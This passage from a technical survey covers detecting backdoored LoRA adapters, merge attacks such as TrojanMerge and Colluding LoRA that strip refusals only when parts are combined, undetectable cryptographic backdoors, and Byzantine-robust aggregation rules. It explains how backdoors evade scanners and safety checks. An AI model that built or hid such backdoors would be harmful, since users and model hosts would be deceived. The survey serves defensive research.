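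*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for a different trace. The change an adapter makes to a matrix can be split into independent components, each with a strength called a singular value. A backdoor that links one trigger to one response might put most of its strength into a single component. For example, strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give the largest component 40% of the total, while strengths of 7, 1, 1 and 1 give it 70%. The scanner calculates five numbers for each of four attention matrices, including the largest component's share and the overall size of the change. A simple statistical model combines the 20 numbers into a score.

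For each of three model families, the scanner was calibrated on 400 honest and 100 poisoned adapters. It then classified 50 new adapters of each kind without a mistake. The test was fairly easy, however, because the poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers and the same shares of poisoned data as the calibration set. Most of the adapters also changed only one layer of the model, far fewer than adapters usually change.

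The two studies disagree about which measures best reveal a backdoor. Lelle found that the size of the changes was the best sign and that most measures of concentration did little better than guessing, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that size was the weakest of their measures. The backdoor's location may partly explain this. Lelle's adapters changed both attention and feed-forward layers. When Lelle replaced the output of one kind of feed-forward matrix with that of a clean adapter, over four neighboring layers, the backdoor's success fell from 73% to 3%. The same replacement in one kind of attention matrix never brought it below 47%. This agrees with the earlier finding that the "Amazon" backdoor lay largely in feed-forward layers. A scanner that checks only attention matrices could miss such backdoors.

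*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of weight scanning. It trained a neural network to identify backdoored adapters from their weights. The test used 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering several attacks, base models and adapter types. The network was right about 99% of the time for adapters that classify text and 100% of the time for adapters that generate it. It also recognized attacks absent from its training, which is better evidence that it generalizes than accuracy on familiar attacks.

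| Screen | What it examines | Result | Attacker in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lelle, probing | Answers after 21 test phrases | Caught 30 of 30 with related phrases, 25 or 26 without | Poisons the training data |
| Lelle, weights | Variation in the size of the changes | Perfect on the small Qwen model, poor on the larger one | Poisons the training data |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 20 statistics from attention matrices | No errors on 100 test adapters for each of three families | Does not know about the scanner |
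| Sun and colleagues | The adapter's weights, read by a neural network | About 99% to 100% accuracy | Also tries five ways to fool the scanner |

A scanner that does well in such tests can still create a lot of work for a site. One that passes all of 50 honest adapters could still wrongly flag up to 6% of honest uploads, at the usual 95% confidence level. Suppose the rate is only 1%, the scanner catches every backdoor, and one upload in 1,000 is poisoned. Among 100,000 uploads, it would flag all 100 poisoned adapters and 999 honest ones, so someone would have to investigate about ten honest contributors for each attacker found.

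### Attackers who expect to be screened

An attacker who knows how a scanner works can train the backdoor to avoid it. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could spread the malicious change over more components, perhaps making the backdoor less reliable, and leave this for future work. Sun and colleagues tested five evasion methods and report that the scanner held up against all of them. One method adds random noise, and the other four are standard techniques for calculating small changes that fool a classifier. Training the backdoor from the start to resemble an honest adapter would be a harder test.

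Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, designed an attack that is harder to detect than simple data poisoning. The attacker starts from someone else's published adapter and doesn't need its training data. A language model writes plausible inputs for the adapter's task, and the adapter supplies the answers. The attacker uses these to train a heavily poisoned adapter. Its backdoor is strong but tends to activate at the wrong times. The attacker then blends this adapter with the original, keeping more of the original in the parts that matter most to the task.

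They tried the attack on four public adapters: a safety classifier, a chatbot, a tool that masks personal information and a medical adviser. The backdoors worked on 67% to 82% of triggered inputs. Task scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original or improved. For the safety classifier, the false trigger rate (the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the hidden behavior) was 7%, compared with 24% after training on heavily poisoned data without the blending step. For the chatbot, the rates were 35% with blending and 74% without it.

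A backdoor with fewer false triggers is harder to find. Lelle's screen worked without the exact trigger because similar phrases also set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues found that their attack responded less to inexact triggers than the earlier attacks they compared it with. Even so, the chatbot showed the hidden behavior on about a third of inputs without the trigger. A tester who knew what to look for would soon notice that, but the behavior was a bias against Joe Biden, which a tester might not think to check for.

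The attack may also be harder to find in the weights, since much of the final adapter comes from a benign one. Chen and colleagues report that it resists existing defenses better than earlier attacks do. Their paper predates the scanners by Lelle and by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether those scanners would catch the attack.

Sun and colleagues also tested repairs that don't rely on detection. The best, fine-mixing, blends a suspect model's weights with clean ones and then trains the result on clean data. It cut one backdoor's success rate from 100% to 7.2% and left accuracy at 96%. Fine-mixing deliberately dilutes the backdoor, so an attacker could counter it as they would ordinary merging, by making the backdoor stronger.

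### A limit from cryptography

Better scanners might catch all the backdoors described so far, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical scanner. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount.

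A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the black-box version of this definition, the algorithm can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. In the white-box version, it can also read all the weights.

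The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The attacker gives the classifier a signature checker, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as its signature. The checker changes the output if the signature is valid. Almost every input has an invalid signature, so the classifier usually works normally.

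This works for any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. Without the key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers differ, so trying more phrases would not reveal the backdoor.

Further training would not necessarily remove the signature checker either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to rebuild any neural network with one extra layer so that it computes the same outputs but ordinary training by gradient descent no longer changes it. Someone who reads the weights might still be able to see the signature checker, because the construction is not designed to hide it.

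The white-box results are stronger but apply to far fewer models. They cover two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer, whose weights come from a random number generator instead of training. The attacker hides a secret pattern in the random numbers and otherwise follows the honest procedure. For the first kind of network, anyone who could detect the pattern could also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on these problems being hard. For the second kind, the proof assumes that it is hard to find a faint, sparse pattern in random data.

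These theorems concern classifiers, and the white-box ones concern networks much simpler than a language model, so they do not show that a language model or a LoRA adapter can contain an undetectable backdoor. A language model's random starting weights also go through a long period of training, and Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors could survive that. Even if they could, someone who contributes an adapter doesn't control the base model's starting weights.

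The paper suggests that backdoors made by poisoning training data probably do leave detectable traces, and all the adapter backdoors described above were made that way. But the theorems weaken the hope that a scanner could one day certify any model as clean. A scanner's success rate covers only the attacks its makers tried, and no number of such tests can rule out an attack built to make a model indistinguishable from a clean one.

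### Harmless parts, harmful whole

Even a perfect screen for single contributions would leave the second premise in doubt. Suppose just two weights decide whether a model refuses harmful requests, and it complies only if the first is between −1 and 1 and the second is at least 1. Both are 0 in the base model, so it refuses. One contributor supplies the task vector (3, 1) and another supplies (−3, 1). If either vector is added to the base model alone, the first weight is out of range and the model still refuses. The average of the vectors is (0, 1), so the merged model complies.

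In this example, each vector's large first entry keeps its second entry from doing harm until the merge cancels the first entries out. Adding the vectors at full strength gives (0, 2), which has the same effect. The harm appears only when the two matching vectors are combined. Averaging (3, 1) with an honest vector such as (0.5, 0.2) gives (1.75, 0.6), and the model still refuses.

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this principle to build an attack called TrojanMerge. The attacker calculates a weight change that would remove a model's refusals, then divides it between two models so that their average contains the whole change. The attacker chooses the division so that each model alone still responds to harmful requests much as before and keeps most of its abilities. The attacker has to supply both models, whereas the attackers in the merging studies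 above supplied one.

Li and colleagues tested two chat models from each of three families on 520 harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of these requests that each model answered.

| Model | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, original | 3.1 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| First model, altered | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.1 |
| Second model, original | 8.1 | 1.9 | 21.9 |
| Second model, altered | 29.0 | 3.1 | 26.2 |
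| Merge of the two originals | 1.9 | 3.1 | 24.0 |
| Merge of the two altered models | 71.9 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

The merged models answered most of the harmful requests. Merging alone does not explain this, since merges of the original models answered 1.9% to 24.0% of them. Only three of the six altered models were about as safe as their originals, although Li and colleagues describe the altered models in general that way. In the two Llama 2 models and one of the Llama 3 models, the share of harmful requests answered rose by more than 20 points. All six also lost between 5 and 16 points on a standard test of general knowledge. A site that compared each altered model with its original would have had good reason to look closer.

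That comparison is possible only if the site knows the original model, and most models on Hugging Face have no documented parent. A fixed limit on harmful answers would be a poor substitute. The original Mistral model answered 25.0% of the requests and its altered version 23.1%, so any limit that excluded the altered version would also exclude the original.

The merging settings also matter a great deal, and Li and colleagues generally reported the ones that produced the most harmful answers. Plain averaging of the two models was the most dangerous. When they shrank the combined change to 40% of its size under plain averaging, the Llama 3 merge answered only 20% of harmful requests. That rate rose sharply when the change was around 60% of its plain-average size, which for two models corresponds to the common coefficient of 0.3 each. Giving one Mistral model nine times the weight of the other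 reduced the rate of harmful answers to 47%.

Li and colleagues also tried a merging method designed to preserve safety, which chooses how much each of the two models contributes by testing the merged result. It took almost everything from one model. They count this as a failure of the defense because the user no longer gets a real merge. But it does keep the two halves of the attack apart, and the lopsided result is a useful warning about combining those two models.

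### Adapters trained to work as a pair

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) separates safe parts from an unsafe whole more cleanly by training two adapters together. Each training step covers each adapter alone and both together. With either adapter alone, the model learns to do that adapter's advertised task and to refuse harmful requests. With both loaded, it learns to answer harmful requests while still handling ordinary ones normally.

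In the main experiments, one adapter rewrote text in the style of Shakespeare and the other did mathematics. On the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, neither adapter alone led the model to answer any of the harmful test requests. With both loaded, it answered 91% or 100% of them, depending on which automatic judge Ding used. Llama 3 reached 98%. The pattern was the same on a second set of harmful requests, but the rates were lower, probably because the training had used examples from the first set.

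The attack needs no trigger in the input, because loading the two adapters together is the trigger. Combining either one with a benign coding adapter did not remove the refusals, so not just any merge would have removed them.

The two adapters showed few of the warning signs seen in TrojanMerge. Both improved the model at their advertised tasks and hardly changed its general knowledge scores. Ding also examined the weights with SafeLoRA, which compares an adapter's changes with the difference between a model with safety training and one without it. The two adapters mostly scored between an honest adapter and an openly harmful one, with no clear gap separating them from either.

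The same thing can happen in image generators. *LoRango* (2026) describes pairs of adapters that each add an ordinary visual effect but together replace what the user asked for with something the attacker chose. The first adapter adds a faint signal to the model's internal calculations. The second makes two changes that cancel each other unless that signal is present, much like the first entries in the toy example. Matching pairs produced the attacker's result in about 98% of images, compared with 3% to 5% for single adapters and 0.5% for pairs that didn't match. With four unrelated adapters also loaded, matching pairs still succeeded 87% to 99% of the time.

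### Testing combinations

A site could also test combinations of adapters, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Among 1,000 adapters there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 pairs and 1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000 groups of three. At one minute per test on a single machine, testing every adapter individually would take 17 hours, every pair 347 days, and every group of three 316 years. With 10,000 adapters, there are almost 50 million pairs. These figures assume one fixed coefficient for every adapter, but users choose their own.

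Many of these combinations don't need testing, because adapters for different base models can't be combined and most compatible pairs will never be used together. Ding suggests concentrating on the riskiest combinations. A site might, for instance, test pairs from the same uploader or pairs that people often download together. An attacker could avoid the same-uploader check by using two accounts.

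The attacker has a similar problem, because the attack does nothing unless someone combines the right parts. A user who picked two of 1,000 adapters at random would have a 1 in 499,500 chance of choosing a particular pair. But people don't choose at random, and Ding points out that an attacker could present the adapters as companion tools and recommend using them together. Splitting the attack into more parts makes each part look safer but makes anyone less likely to collect them all. In Ding's experiments on Llama 3, two parts were enough to make the individual adapters about as safe as the base model, and adding a fourth made almost no difference. Pairs are therefore the most practical form of the attack and the easiest for a site to test.

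Checking is much easier for the user who does the merging, because they have only one combination to test. A model that answers 72% of harmful requests would refuse ten in a row about three times in a million, if each answer were independent of the others. Ten requests would thus be enough to expose any of the TrojanMerge merges, and a few more would distinguish them from an unpoisoned Mistral merge that answers a quarter of such requests. The check takes almost no effort, but a site can't do it for its users, because the merged model often exists only on their own computers.

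This test works because both attacks remove refusals in general. An attacker could instead split an ordinary backdoor between two adapters, so that the harmful behavior requires both adapters and a trigger in the input. The merged model would then refuse all ten requests, and the user would have to search for an unknown trigger, as a site does when it screens a single adapter. Ding cites an earlier attack, MergeBackdoor, that does much the same with whole models.

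## How Byzantine-robust aggregation rules work

Robust aggregation rules compare all the updates that contributors send in a round, whereas screening judges each contribution separately. The rules limit how far a few updates can move the result, without deciding which ones are poisoned. Each update is a vector (a list of numbers) with one proposed change for each trainable weight. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that the rules they study work equally well if contributors send their whole updated models instead.

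### Generals and averages

The word "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In the paper's scenario, generals of the Byzantine army have surrounded a city and must agree on a plan, but they can communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors. A traitor might tell one general to attack and another to retreat. The generals stand for the parts of a computer system, and the traitors for parts that fail in the worst possible way. A system that can cope with such failures can also cope with milder ones, such as the crashes, faulty hardware and unreliable connections that Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) list in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*.

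*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to training. It assumes that up to f of the n contributors are Byzantine. They know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates, and they can coordinate. The server is honest and sees every update, which makes its task easier than the generals'. Without a server, a dishonest participant could again send different updates to different participants.

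The usual way to combine updates is to average them, but a single attacker can shift the average as far as they like. Suppose four honest contributors propose changes of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to one weight, and a malicious one proposes 10. The average of the honest values is 1.05, but the malicious value raises it to 14.2 / 5 = 2.84. An attacker who knows the other values can choose the result exactly. To make the average −50, for example, the attacker sends 5 × (−50) − 4.2 = −254.2.

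Blanchard and colleagues proved that the same attack works against any rule that multiplies each update by a fixed nonzero number and adds the results. The formula for merging task vectors has this form, with the merging coefficients as the fixed numbers. This helps explain why amplifying a backdoor before a merge is effective.

A rule that always outputs zero would resist every attack, as Yin and colleagues remark, but the model would learn nothing. A useful rule has to output a value close to the average of the honest values, here 1.05, without information about which values are honest.

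### The middle value for each weight

The coordinate-wise median handles every weight separately. If xᵢₖ is the change that contributor i proposes for weight k, then

resultₖ = median of x₁ₖ, x₂ₖ, …, xₙₖ

The server sorts the n values and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if n is even. In the example this gives 1.1, and it would still give 1.1 if the attacker sent a million. As long as fewer than half of the contributors are Byzantine, the median stays within the range of the honest values.

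The trimmed mean keeps more of the information. For each weight, the server sorts the values, removes the b largest and the b smallest, and averages the rest:

resultₖ = (sum of the n − 2b middle values) / (n − 2b)

With b = 1, the trimmed mean removes 0.9 and 10 and returns (1.0 + 1.1 + 1.2) / 3 = 1.1. It can also handle attackers as long as they are fewer than half of the contributors, but b must be at least the number of attackers, so the server needs an upper bound on that number. Suppose two of the five contributors send 10 and the honest values are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. Trimming one value from each end leaves 1.0, 1.1 and 10, which average 4.03, while the median is still 1.1.

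Neither rule identifies the attacker. If the malicious value were 1.3 instead of 10, both rules would still return 1.1, and the trimmed mean would still discard the 0.9 from an honest contributor.

Both require little computation. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Fixing by Mixing* that the median takes about nd operations, where d is the number of trainable weights. Plain averaging takes about the same number. The trimmed mean takes about nd log n because it requires sorting.

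Aggregating each weight separately can produce an update that no contributor proposed. Suppose three contributors send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for each weight is 0, so the model doesn't change, even though every contributor proposed a change.

### The geometric median

The geometric median treats each update as a single point in space and looks for the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

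result = the v that minimizes ‖v − x₁‖ + ‖v − x₂‖ + … + ‖v − xₙ‖

Here ‖v − xᵢ‖ is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all weights. For the three vectors above, the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), so each contributor's proposal has some effect. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the five-number example again gives 1.1.

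Because the formula doesn't square the distances, a distant point has no more influence than a near one. The rule can therefore handle attackers as long as they are fewer than half of the contributors, and the server doesn't need to know how many there are. Squaring the distances would make the result the plain average, which an attacker could move anywhere by sending a distant point.

No simple formula gives the answer, so servers approximate it with a procedure called Weiszfeld's algorithm:

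1. Start from a guess, such as the plain average.
2. Measure the distance from the guess to each update.
3. Take a weighted average of the updates, giving each a weight of one divided by its distance, and use this as the new guess.
4. Repeat from step 2.

A smoothed version avoids dividing by zero when the guess equals an update. In the example, the guess starts at 2.84 and moves to 1.58, 1.21 and 1.19 in three steps, then more slowly towards 1.1. Each step takes about nd operations. The experiments in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) used three steps per round, as the method's designers advised.

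### Krum and Multi-Krum

Another approach is to select one of the submitted updates. Blanchard and colleagues showed that two attackers working together can defeat a rule that selects the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Suppose the four honest contributors send the same values as before, and one attacker sends 100. This pulls the average away from the honest values, so the second attacker can send 20.84, which is the average of all six values. Since the average minimizes the sum of squared distances, the rule selects 20.84.

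The server could instead examine every group of n − f updates, find the most tightly clustered one and ignore the rest. That takes far too long when there are many contributors. With 100 contributors, 20 of them malicious, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ groups to check.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, is a compromise. It scores each update by its distance to its nearest neighbors only:

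score(i) = sum of ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ closest to xᵢ

The server measures the distance between every pair of updates, calculates the scores and uses the update with the lowest score. If there is a tie, it uses the tied update from the lowest-numbered contributor.

In the example, n = 5 and f = 1, so each value is scored against its two nearest neighbors. For 1.0, these are 0.9 and 1.1, which gives a score of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The value 1.1 also scores 0.02, while 0.9 and 1.2 score 0.05. The malicious 10 scores 8.8² + 8.9² = 156.65. Krum therefore picks 1.0 or 1.1, depending on how the contributors are numbered.

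Krum can handle f malicious contributors out of n only if 2f + 2 is less than n, so slightly less than half can be malicious. It computes the distance between every pair of contributors' updates across all d trainable weights, which takes about n²d operations. Ten contributors require 45 distances, and 1,000 require 499,500.

Krum also discards most of the honest contributors' updates, since it uses only one update per round. That update reflects the random variation in one contributor's examples, which averaging would have largely canceled out.

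Multi-Krum averages several updates with low scores:

result = (sum of the m selected updates) / m

*PIRATE* (2019), a paper on distributed training over 5G networks, describes Multi-Krum as lying between Krum and plain averaging, because m = 1 gives Krum and m = n gives the average. Its version calculates the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. With m = 2, it would average 1.0 and 1.1 in the example and return 1.05, exactly the honest average.

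Blanchard and colleagues analyzed a slower version, which runs Krum, removes the selected update and repeats the process until it has m updates. This version requires 2f + 2 < n − m, which five contributors with one attacker can't satisfy for any m. Blanchard and colleagues mentioned the faster version as an alternative and left open whether it is equally resilient.

### Bulyan

Straight-line distance becomes a weak test when updates have many entries. Suppose each update has a million entries, and any two honest updates differ by about 0.01 in each entry. The squared distance between them is 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100. The average of the honest updates is at a squared distance of about 50 from each of them. An attacker could send that average with one entry changed by 5, which is 500 times the usual difference. Its squared distance to each honest update would be only about 75, so Krum would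 select the malicious update over any honest one.

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) proposed Bulyan to prevent attacks of this kind. It combines a selection of whole updates with a separate check of each weight:

1. Run Krum repeatedly, removing the selected update each time, until θ updates have been chosen. θ can be at most n − 2f.
2. For each weight, sort the θ proposed values and find their median.
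3. Average the γ values closest to that median, where γ can be at most θ − 2f.

As a formula, with Sₖ standing for those γ values,

resultₖ = (sum of the values in Sₖ) / γ

Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 contributors to tolerate f malicious ones, so it can handle slightly less than a quarter of them being malicious. Even one attacker requires seven contributors, so the five-number example is too small. Suppose two more honest contributors join and send 0.8 and 1.3. The server can then select five of the seven values and average three of those. Even if it selected the malicious 10 along with 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the median would be 1.1. The three values closest to the median are 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, which average 1.1.

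Bulyan takes about n²d operations, as Krum does, if the server saves the distances and reuses them in each selection. Like Krum, it slows learning because it discards honest contributions. In *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019) designed a variant, multi-Bulyan, to reduce this slowdown, and proved that it learns at (n − f)/n of the speed of averaging, which is 80% with 25 contributors, five of them attackers.

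### Centered clipping and worker momentum

Centered clipping keeps every update but limits how far each one can move the result. The server starts from a reference point v, normally the result of the previous round, and chooses a radius τ. It then calculates

new v = v + (1/n) × sum over all i of (xᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖xᵢ − v‖)

An update within distance τ of the reference point counts in full. If an update is farther away, the server shortens its difference from the reference point to length τ and keeps the direction. In the example, if v is 1.0 and τ is 0.5, the honest differences are −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the attacker's is 9, which the server cuts to 0.5. The new v is 1.0 + 0.7/5 = 1.14. The attacker can't move the result by more than τ/n, here 0.1, in one step, however large a value it sends.

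Karimireddy and colleagues use a single step per round by default, which takes about nd operations. They proved that the rule works if up to 10% of contributors are malicious, and left open whether a better analysis could raise that limit. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has since raised it to just under half.

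Wang and colleagues also found that repeating the step doesn't remove the error, because a clipped attacker keeps pulling the result in the same direction. In the example, the result settles at 1.175, further from the honest average than after one step. Their alternative ignores updates outside the radius, and with the same starting point and radius it settles at 1.05. But it ignores honest updates outside the radius too. If v started at 0 with τ still at 0.5, all five values would be too far away and the result would never move. Wang and colleagues avoid this by making the radius depend on how far the starting point is from the honest average.

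All of these rules can still let through a push small enough to pass for ordinary variation, and an attacker can repeat it every round. Karimireddy and colleagues therefore combine a robust rule with worker momentum, in which each honest contributor sends a running average of its updates instead of the latest one:

new momentum = (1 − β) × latest update + β × previous momentum

The procedure in each round is as follows:

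1. The server sends out the current model.
2. Each contributor calculates an update from a few of its examples.
3. The contributor blends the update into its momentum and sends the momentum to the server.
4. The server combines the momenta with centered clipping or another robust rule, then changes the model accordingly.

With β = 0.9, the momentum reflects roughly the last ten updates. Suppose honest updates vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.3, which would easily hide an attacker's steady push of 0.1. If the variation is independent from round to round, the momentum's standard deviation eventually falls to about 0.07. The attacker's push doesn't cancel out, so it becomes easier to distinguish from honest variation. The method assumes that the same contributors are malicious throughout, and Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants to stop attackers from posing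 as someone else.

### Mixing updates before combining them

Rules that select a middle value can fail even without an attacker if honest contributors disagree. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which nearly equal numbers of contributors hold +1 and −1. The average is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum return +1 or −1, ignoring almost half the contributors.

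Their remedy, bucketing, is a step the server carries out before applying another rule:

1. Shuffle the n updates at random.
2. Divide them into groups, or buckets, of at most s updates each.
3. Average the updates in each bucket.
4. Apply the robust rule to the bucket averages.

Suppose six contributors hold +1 and five hold −1, so the average is 0.09 and the median is 1. If the contributors are shuffled into buckets of two, many buckets contain one of each and average to 0. The median of the bucket averages is 0 in 87% of shuffles and 0.5 in the rest. Both values are closer to the true average than the original median is.

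Bucketing takes little computation and leaves fewer inputs for the robust rule to process. However, a single malicious update contaminates its whole bucket. The values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 10 might fall into buckets of (0.9, 1.2), (1.0, 10) and (1.1), with averages of 1.05, 5.5 and 1.1. The median is still 1.1, but one input in three is bad instead of one in five. Wang and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, buckets of two halve the share of attackers that a rule can handle, from a half to a quarter. If a tenth of contributors are malicious, a rule that tolerates just under half can safely use buckets of up to four.

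Nearest-neighbor mixing, which Allouah and colleagues proposed, doesn't depend on chance. For each update, the server finds the n − f nearest updates, including the update itself, and replaces it with their average:

yᵢ = (sum of the n − f updates closest to xᵢ) / (n − f)

The server then applies a robust rule to y₁, …, yₙ. In the five-number example, each average covers four values. The four values nearest to any honest value are the honest ones, so each honest value becomes their average, 1.05. The malicious 10 becomes (10 + 1.2 + 1.1 + 1.0) / 4 = 3.325. The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and Krum now all return 1.05.

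Mixing works perfectly here because the malicious value is so far from the others. If an attacker sent a value closer to the honest ones, it would enter some of their averages. Mixing also takes about n²d operations, as many as Krum, because the server again has to compare every pair of updates.

### Rules that use a trusted reference

All the rules above rely on an honest majority. If attackers outnumber honest contributors, the attackers determine what looks normal, as Shome and Eiers (2026) explain in *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*. A server with its own trusted reference doesn't have to rely on the majority.

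*FLTrust* (2020) provides this reference by having the server collect a small, clean training set, called the root dataset. In each round, the server trains on this data to produce its own update, x₀, and compares the contributors' updates with it:

1. Give each update a trust score sᵢ equal to its cosine similarity with x₀, or 0 if the similarity is negative.
2. Rescale each update to the same length as x₀.
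3. Average the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

As a formula,

result = sum of sᵢ × (‖x₀‖ / ‖xᵢ‖) × xᵢ, divided by the sum of the sᵢ

An update gets the full score if it points in the same direction as the server's update, and a score of 0 if it is at a right angle to it. The updates in the example are single numbers, so their direction can only be positive or negative. If the server's value is 1.0, all five contributions become 1.0, including the malicious 10. A malicious −10 would get a score of 0.

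In tests on six datasets, *FLTrust* produced models as good as those from plain averaging without an attack, even when a large fraction of contributors were malicious and adapted their attack to the rule.

This protection requires trust in whoever chooses the root dataset, because poisoned examples in it would distort every comparison. The dataset also has to resemble the contributors' data, which the server can't see. If the server for a group of hospitals trained on general medical text, a hospital with unusual patients could get a low score for an honest update.

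Fang and colleagues proposed two other defenses that need trusted data, in this case a validation set. One removes the updates that most increase the model's error rate on that set, and the other removes those that most increase its loss, a finer measure of error. The server then applies an ordinary robust rule to the rest. In their experiments, the test based on loss worked better, though it stopped only some attacks. Neither test is likely to find a backdoor unless the validation set contains the trigger, because a backdoor hardly affects accuracy on other inputs.

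Shome and Eiers assign trust without a root dataset. Their server applies lossy compression to every update and measures what was lost. Updates whose lost detail differs from the majority's get less weight in a coordinate-wise median. Of seven methods tested with nine malicious contributors among 25, theirs was the most accurate in seven of 18 tests and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. The server doesn't need to know how many attackers there are, but honest contributors must again be in the majority.

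### The rules compared

In the table, n is the number of contributors, f the number of malicious ones and d the number of trainable weights. The compute figures leave out constant factors.

| Rule | Idea | Malicious contributors it can handle | Cost per round | What it throws away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | Take the middle value for each weight | Under half (12 of 25) | nd | All but the middle one or two values for each weight |
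| Trimmed mean | Remove the extremes for each weight, average the rest | Under half (12 of 25), with a known upper limit | nd log n | The b highest and b lowest values for each weight |
| Geometric median | Find the point with the smallest total distance to all updates | Under half (12 of 25) | nd per step | The extra pull of distant updates |
| Krum | Pick the update closest to its neighbors | Fewer than (n − 2)/2 (11 of 25) | n²d | All updates but one |
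| Multi-Krum | Average m updates with low Krum scores | Fewer than (n − m − 2)/2 in the repeated version (8 of 25 if m = 5) | n²d in one pass, about m times that if repeated | All updates but m |
| Bulyan | Select updates with Krum, then average near the median | At most (n − 3)/4 (5 of 25) | n²d | At least 2f updates, then at least 2f more values for each weight |
| Centered clipping | Limit each update's distance from a reference point | 10% in the first proof (2 of 25), under half in a later one (12 of 25) | nd per step | The part of each difference beyond the radius |
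| Bucketing, then another rule | Average random groups first | In the worst case, the other rule's limit divided by the bucket size | nd, plus the other rule on fewer inputs | Differences within each bucket |
| Nearest-neighbor mixing, then another rule | Average each update with its neighbors first | Under half, within the other rule's limit | n²d, plus the other rule | The f most distant updates from each average |
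| *FLTrust* | Weight updates by agreement with the server's own | No honest majority needed, but a clean root dataset is | nd, plus the server's own training | Updates that point away from the server's, and the length of all the others |

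## What the theorems guarantee, and under which premises

A rule that can handle 12 malicious contributors out of 25 still lets them move the result. The theorems about these rules prove a limit on how far those contributors can move it in one round. Researchers have used that limit to work out how good the model can be after many rounds.

### Krum's original guarantee

In this theory, an update is a gradient, which measures how steeply the loss rises as each weight increases. The server reduces the loss by moving the weights a small step in the opposite direction. Honest contributors calculate the gradient from a random sample of their examples, so an honest update is the true gradient g plus random error.

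Blanchard and colleagues introduced a property called (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, where α is an angle of less than 90 degrees. A rule F has this property if, whatever f of the n contributors send,

⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0

Here E F is the rule's output averaged over the random samples, and the angle brackets denote the inner product. The inner product is positive when two vectors are less than 90 degrees apart, so on average the server moves downhill on the loss. A second condition limits how much the output varies. Under standard assumptions, training with such a rule drives the gradient to zero.

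Krum has the property if 2f + 2 < n, the honest updates are independent draws from one distribution, and

η(n, f) × √d × σ < ‖g‖

where √d × σ is the typical length of the random error in one honest update, and

η(n, f) = √(2 × (n − f + (f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1)) / (n − 2f − 2)))

With ten contributors, two of them malicious, this factor is √(2 × (8 + 40/4)) = 6, so the true gradient must be more than six times as long as the random error.

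This last condition is the weak point of the theorem. Training shrinks the gradient but not the random error, so the condition fails as the model approaches a good solution. Contributors can reduce the error by using more examples per update, but they need four times as many each time the gradient halves. The condition is also harder to meet for large models, because the error adds up over all d weights even if only a few of them matter to the task.

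The proof for Krum also had a gap. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that it treats an honest update selected by Krum as if it had been chosen in advance. Krum selects an update after comparing all of them, so the one it selects could be much further from the true gradient than a typical one. Their own proof, for Krum combined with bucketing, avoids this mistake but applies only when less than a quarter of contributors are malicious.

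*Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) relaxes the assumption that each contributor's update is either entirely honest or entirely malicious. Suppose each of ten contributors sends an update with one corrupted entry, each in a different position. Krum selects one of the submitted updates, so its output has to contain a corrupted entry. The coordinate-wise median handles each weight separately, so it still has at least nine good values for every weight.

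### The distance from the honest average

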